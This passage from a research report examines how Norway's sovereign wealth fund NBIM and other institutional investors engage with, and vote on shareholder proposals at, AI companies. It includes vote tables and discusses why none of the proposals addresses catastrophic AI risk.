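- In the 2025 test, AI brings smaller productivity gains than the market expects, future cash flows shrink and investors demand more compensation for holding shares. The fund loses 35%.

These losses are smaller than the one in the speech, mainly because the speech combined an AI crash with a trade war and a debt crisis.

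Both tests assume that AI disappoints. An investor who worried only about that would want the technology to advance faster, but catastrophic risk comes mostly from very capable AI. A catastrophe could also wreck the fund, and NBIM may have considered one. Norges Bank keeps the details of its continuing geopolitical scenarios secret, including those for unlikely events with very large consequences. But the AI scenarios it describes in public are about earnings.

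Bache and Tangen nevertheless advised against limiting how much of the index any market, sector or company may make up, mainly because a cap could make the fund miss out on returns from the most successful companies. They also thought caps were a poor tool for this problem, because expectations about AI affect prices well outside the technology sector, and because a cap on one company would stop working if the company split up. They concluded that the risk "must be accepted as a feature of a market-weighted index".

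If the ministry agrees, the fund will remain a large owner of the companies that build frontier AI. But Bache and Tangen also wrote in the letter that it had become more important for others to see the fund as a financial investor, because politics now affects more of its returns. The fund will therefore probably hesitate to use its influence over these companies to campaign on AI safety.

### How much an interview can show

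Tangen explicitly warns about the fund's value and gives numbers, and Smith Ihenacho's example of the refused loan is clearly about harm to individuals. They have said much less about harm to humanity. The only examples are a metaphor Tangen used about a space shuttle and questions he asked a guest who had raised the subject himself. These show that he is aware of the risk, but in neither case did he say that he thinks a catastrophe is likely or that the fund should do anything to prevent one.

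Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, has been much more direct than Tangen. In September 2026, a week after Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly warned about the speed of AI development, Støre said the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). The reports of Tangen's June interview and August speech contain nothing similar, and no comment on the year's AI security incidents or on calls for a pause. The interview and the speech both came before Hubinger's warning, and Tangen may well have spoken about these things elsewhere.

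Even a clear statement from Tangen would not be NBIM's policy. Journalists choose most of the subjects and quotations in an interview, and a chief executive can speak more freely there than in a document. At Arendalsuka, Tangen described his job as earning "as much money as possible for this fund". The September letter carries more weight than any of the interviews because it is the central bank's formal advice, signed by the governor. An interview is better evidence when it contains a promise or threat that outsiders can check. Few of Tangen's remarks do, but he said the fund could vote against boards that do nothing about AI, and NBIM publishes its votes.

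## How investors have engaged and voted, and what surveys find

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) publishes its votes but discloses much less about its meetings with companies. AI came up in 631 of those meetings in 2023, about a fifth of the total, up from 177 in 2022, according to its *Responsible investment 2023* report. These counts are a weak measure of concern about safety, because ChatGPT had just made AI a common subject among chief executives and many of the conversations were probably about revenue.

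### What NBIM has raised with companies

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) also holds thematic dialogues, in which it talks to selected companies about one subject over a longer period. In 2023 it began one on responsible AI with five technology companies that play a key role in developing AI. By 2024 it was talking to 15 technology and consumer companies and 11 in pharmaceuticals and healthcare, according to its report *Thematic dialogues in 2024*. The report does not name the companies, but the original five very likely included Alphabet or Microsoft.

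With both groups, NBIM wanted to explain its view, understand how the companies govern AI, and encourage them to manage risks to business, people and society. These aims are broad enough to cover almost any question about AI, including one about tests for biological weapons. Since NBIM stated the same aims for a drug company as for a frontier developer, the talks probably followed its general text fairly closely.

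Its priorities in 2023 were harm to children online, AI in healthcare, and how the boards of AI developers oversee their work. Only the last is mainly about the companies that build the models. In the 2024 interview that Cyprus Mail carried, Smith Ihenacho said a board should know its AI policy, whether the company is high or low risk, where customers encounter AI, and how transparent the company is.

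Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) gives no figure for its dialogues with companies about AI in *Responsible investment 2025*. The report's table of meeting topics has rows for data privacy (16 meetings) and children's rights (14) but none for AI. The talks may have continued under another heading. Still, the 2023 report had a section on responsible AI, while the 2025 report mostly discusses AI as a tool NBIM uses.

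Since 2025 NBIM has used large language models to screen every company on the day it enters the fund's share portfolio. The models search public information for possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud, often in local-language media that commercial data providers miss, as RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks* also reported. Staff review the findings, and NBIM says it has several times sold shares before the market reacted. NBIM's examples do not include unsafe AI development.

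According to TradeArabia, the team that monitors these risks has used Anthropic's model Claude since November 2024. NBIM was therefore a customer of Anthropic two years before it could buy the shares on an exchange, and customers have influence too. PRI, an international network of responsible investors, reported that a conference panel saw demand for responsible AI vendors as a key driver of better governance where regulation is missing. NBIM could ask for a supplier's safety tests as a condition of buying, without a shareholder vote.

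The effect of NBIM's talks with companies is easier to judge on climate than on AI. NBIM compared 59 companies it had asked to adopt net-zero targets with similar companies it had not approached. Of the 59, 17% set science-based targets, more than in the comparison groups. This is a reasonable test, although NBIM ran the analysis itself and companies set targets for many reasons. NBIM has published no similar analysis for AI. To do so, it would first need to make a request specific enough for an outsider to see whether a company had met it.

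### Which companies other investors choose

Federated Hermes, the group that EOS belongs to, also invests money itself. According to Majority Action, one of its engagement programmes focuses on small and mid-sized application software companies rather than frontier developers. The reasoning is that these companies turn AI models into products people use, so they decide on the safeguards and how to handle data. Smaller companies also give investors better access to their managers.

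This is a sensible way to reduce bias or privacy violations. It works less well for catastrophic risk, because a software company that rents a model cannot protect the model's weights or decide whether its developer should train a more dangerous one. One of the programme's five themes is AI safety in areas where unintended consequences can be severe, but the companies it has chosen can address only part of that problem. American pension funds have other priorities. In 2025 the California teachers' fund CalSTRS asked 18 companies about AI's effects on their workers.

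The largest joint effort, the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, has engaged big technology companies since 2022. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social impact, convenes the coalition, and Amundi, Fidelity International, Candriam and Boston Common Asset Management lead it. The Norwegian manager DNB Asset Management has used the coalition to press Microsoft, one of DNB's key holdings.

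Since 2024 the coalition has asked companies to publish ethical principles for AI, explain which tools they use to apply them, show that they govern AI well, and assess AI's impact on human rights, especially in high-risk uses. A thorough human rights assessment could cover the risk of mass casualties, but companies usually assess a particular use of a product. The coalition's four requests don't include tests for dangerous capabilities or thresholds that would trigger safeguards.

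### What shareholders have voted on

In *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (2025), Lindsey Stewart and River Meng of the research firm Morningstar studied 15 proposals on AI that went to a vote between December 2023 and February 2025. Twelve of the proposals were at five companies, and the table lists these with the study's results. The last column leaves out the votes of founders, executives, directors and strategic investors.

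| Company and meeting | Subject of the proposal | Support | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | AI misinformation | 21% | 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | 38% | 38% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI and human rights | 10% | 11% |
| Meta, May 2024 | AI misinformation | 17% | 54% |
| Meta, May 2024 | AI-driven targeted advertising | 14% | 46% |
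| Alphabet, June 2024 | AI misinformation | 18% | 46% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | AI-driven targeted advertising | 19% | 48% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Board committee's responsibility for AI | 7% | 19% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | AI misinformation | 19% | 19% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Sources of AI data | 36% | 36% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | AI in oil and gas production | 10% | 10% |
| Apple, February 2025 | Ethical acquisition and use of AI data | 12% | 12% |

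None of the 15 proposals was about catastrophic risk. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis, which researches company ballots and recommends votes to investors, followed Alphabet, Amazon and Meta through the 2026 season. Its *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) covers subjects including deepfakes, discrimination, training data, workers and data centres' energy use, but not dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The proposal closest to catastrophic risk was Alphabet's Proposal 11 in June 2026, which asked for more transparency about the risks when governments use the company's cloud and AI. Military uses of AI could do enormous harm, but the proposal concerned Alphabet's customers more than what its models can do.

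Investors can vote only on proposals that somebody has filed, so the votes can't show how they would respond to one on catastrophic risk. But NBIM can file its own proposals on subjects it considers important enough, as it did on climate, with four in 2023 and three more in 2024.

According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2024*, NBIM decides how to vote on a shareholder proposal by considering whether the topic is relevant to value or risk, whether the proposal would micromanage the company, and whether the company is already doing enough. A proposal that set a capability threshold for Meta's models would probably be too prescriptive for NBIM to support. NBIM would be more likely to support one that asked Meta to report how its board oversees dangerous-capability tests, because most of the sustainability proposals it supports ask for more disclosure.

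### How NBIM and L&G voted

NBIM supported between 40% and 60% of the 15 proposals, which put it among the three least supportive of the 15 European managers that Stewart and Meng examined. That was still a higher share than the 34% of all sustainability proposals it backed in 2024. NBIM sides with the board by default because shareholders elect the board and entrust it with running the company, according to its *Our voting* (2024).

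NBIM's later votes are hard to fit to a single rule. In late 2025 it opposed a shareholder proposal that Microsoft assess its human rights checks, filed after reports that the Israeli military used Microsoft products for mass surveillance (Skjeseth, 2025, *Norway*). Six months later it joined a coalition of more than 40 investors in supporting Proposal 11 at Alphabet against management (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). Both proposals concerned what governments do with a company's technology. NBIM may have thought Microsoft's existing checks were better than Alphabet's, or preferred the wording of the Alphabet proposal.

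Norges Bank Investment Management backed five of ten shareholder proposals at Meta in May 2026, including one for an assessment of how AI affects data privacy, according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment*. But it said it opposed a proposal at one company for a report on the improper use of outside data to develop AI products, because it saw no significant gaps in how the company managed or reported the risk.

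Votes against directors would be a better test of Tangen's warning that the fund could oppose boards that do nothing about AI. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) has opposed prominent directors at AI companies, but for other reasons. It withheld support from John Elkann at Meta because it doubted that he had enough time for the job. It said it voted against Satya Nadella at Microsoft because he is both chair and chief executive. In 2025 it opposed directors at 35 companies with heightened sustainability risks, 28 of them over environmental failures and seven over social ones. It has not said whether AI was a factor in any of the seven.

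L&G's voting conflicted more sharply with its stated expectations. In 2023 it warned of "cataclysmic risks" and asked every company to name a board member or committee accountable for AI. A June 2024 proposal at Alphabet closely matched this request. It would have made the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI and for making sure that management followed the company's AI principles. L&G voted against it, saying the "existing board structure appears adequate". Aberdeen, another British manager, voted in favour, noting that the committee's charter already listed other major risks and that adding AI would take little redrafting.

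L&G may have believed that Alphabet already met its request in practice. Even so, L&G declined an easy opportunity to get a frontier developer's commitment in writing. It supported a larger share of the 15 proposals than NBIM did, so it is not generally hostile to them. Stewart and Meng's comparison of asset managers does not cover the advice EOS gives its clients.

### What minority shareholders can achieve

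The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares with ten votes each, so no proposal can pass at either company without their support. Glass Lewis puts their share of the votes at 52.9% at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, although they own less than 20% of either company's economic value. If every other shareholder at Meta supported a proposal, it would get 39.2% of the vote. In 2024 a majority of Meta's independent shareholders supported a proposal for a report on AI misinformation, but its official result was 17%.

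In 2026, shareholders proposed ending the founders' extra votes by giving every share one vote. The proposals received 26.5% of the vote at Meta and 31.2% at Alphabet. If the founders opposed them and everyone voted, about two-thirds of the other votes at each company were in favour. The founders' extra votes defeated these proposals and could defeat any proposal on safety.

A shareholder vote may influence a board even if the proposal fails. NBIM believes that even a non-binding proposal can prompt a board to act if enough shareholders support it, and there is some evidence for this. In 2024 NBIM filed climate proposals at three American energy companies. It withdrew two after the companies agreed to disclose more, which was a real gain. The third, at the pipeline company Kinder Morgan, got about 31% of the vote, and management then made a vague promise to pay attention to climate risks.

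NBIM's influence also extends beyond its own shares. When it announces that it will vote against a board's position, dissent rises by three percentage points on average, according to preliminary results from its work with academic researchers. That increase is more than twice the fund's typical stake in a large technology company.

These are good reasons to vote, but they apply less to Meta than to most companies. A chief executive who loses 40% of the vote usually has to worry about next year's election of directors. Zuckerberg doesn't, because he controls Meta, though a protest vote can still embarrass him. Similar support at Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, which have no controlling founder, would put more pressure on the board.

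Shareholders have also become less supportive of AI proposals. Glass Lewis found that support for those at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The 2024 average depends on which proposals count as AI proposals, since the six from that year in Stewart and Meng's list averaged 14%. Even from that lower figure, support had roughly halved by 2026. A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI received 3.7% in 2026, down from 7% for a similar one two years earlier.

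Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. NBIM similarly cited declining quality when its support for sustainability proposals of all kinds fell to 23% in 2025. If they are right, a well-written proposal on frontier safety might do better than these averages, though boards have little reason to worry about a vote of 7.6%.

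### What the surveys count

Surveys cover far more investors than these examples, though none measures concern about catastrophic risk. Stewart and Meng found that the 15 European managers supported 77% of the AI proposals on average, and the 20 American managers 30%. BlackRock supported one of the 15 proposals, and Vanguard and State Street supported none. Those who opposed a proposal and gave a reason mostly argued that the company was already doing enough, or that the request was too specific or burdensome. None of them said that AI was financially unimportant.

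European managers supported 84% of the AI proposals that won at least 30% of independent votes, compared with 96% of environmental and social proposals generally that reached that threshold. They vote for most such proposals, so their support for those on AI does not show that they are especially worried about it. American managers supported 41% of the AI proposals and 35% of the environmental and social ones generally.

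Majority Action counted 18 AI proposals that went to a vote in 2025, of which eight won more than 20% of independent votes and five more than 30%. These figures suggest more support than Glass Lewis's 9.8% for the same year, mainly because they exclude insiders' votes and cover more companies. Majority Action is an advocacy group that chose its examples of stewardship to highlight early movers, and it does not present them as a comprehensive survey.

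In *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026), the consultancy Sodali & Co reviewed the policies, rather than the votes, of 65 large investment managers. It found that 26 set out explicit expectations on AI governance in their voting guidelines or position papers, another 15 described talks with companies about AI, and the remaining 24 did neither. Managers commonly asked for boards with the right skills, a formal AI policy, attention to AI in strategy and risk management, and better disclosure. These are the general safeguards that NBIM and the others ask for.

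Sodali advises listed companies on governance, so it has a commercial interest in telling them that investors expect more. Its count can still be consistent with Majority Action's finding that none of the 25 largest American managers mentions AI in its voting policy, because Sodali also included position papers and did not limit its sample to the largest American firms. But an investor with a position paper on AI has not necessarily changed how it votes.

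*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. Most participants worked in stewardship teams for listed shares. They discussed which aims and actions investors could realistically pursue and what support they would need.

Interviews and roundtables are much better than a count of votes for finding out why investors hesitate, since a stewardship manager can explain reasons that a voting record doesn't include. But they can't show how common a view is. People who join a roundtable on AI governance are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and stewardship teams don't always have the final say on how their firms vote.
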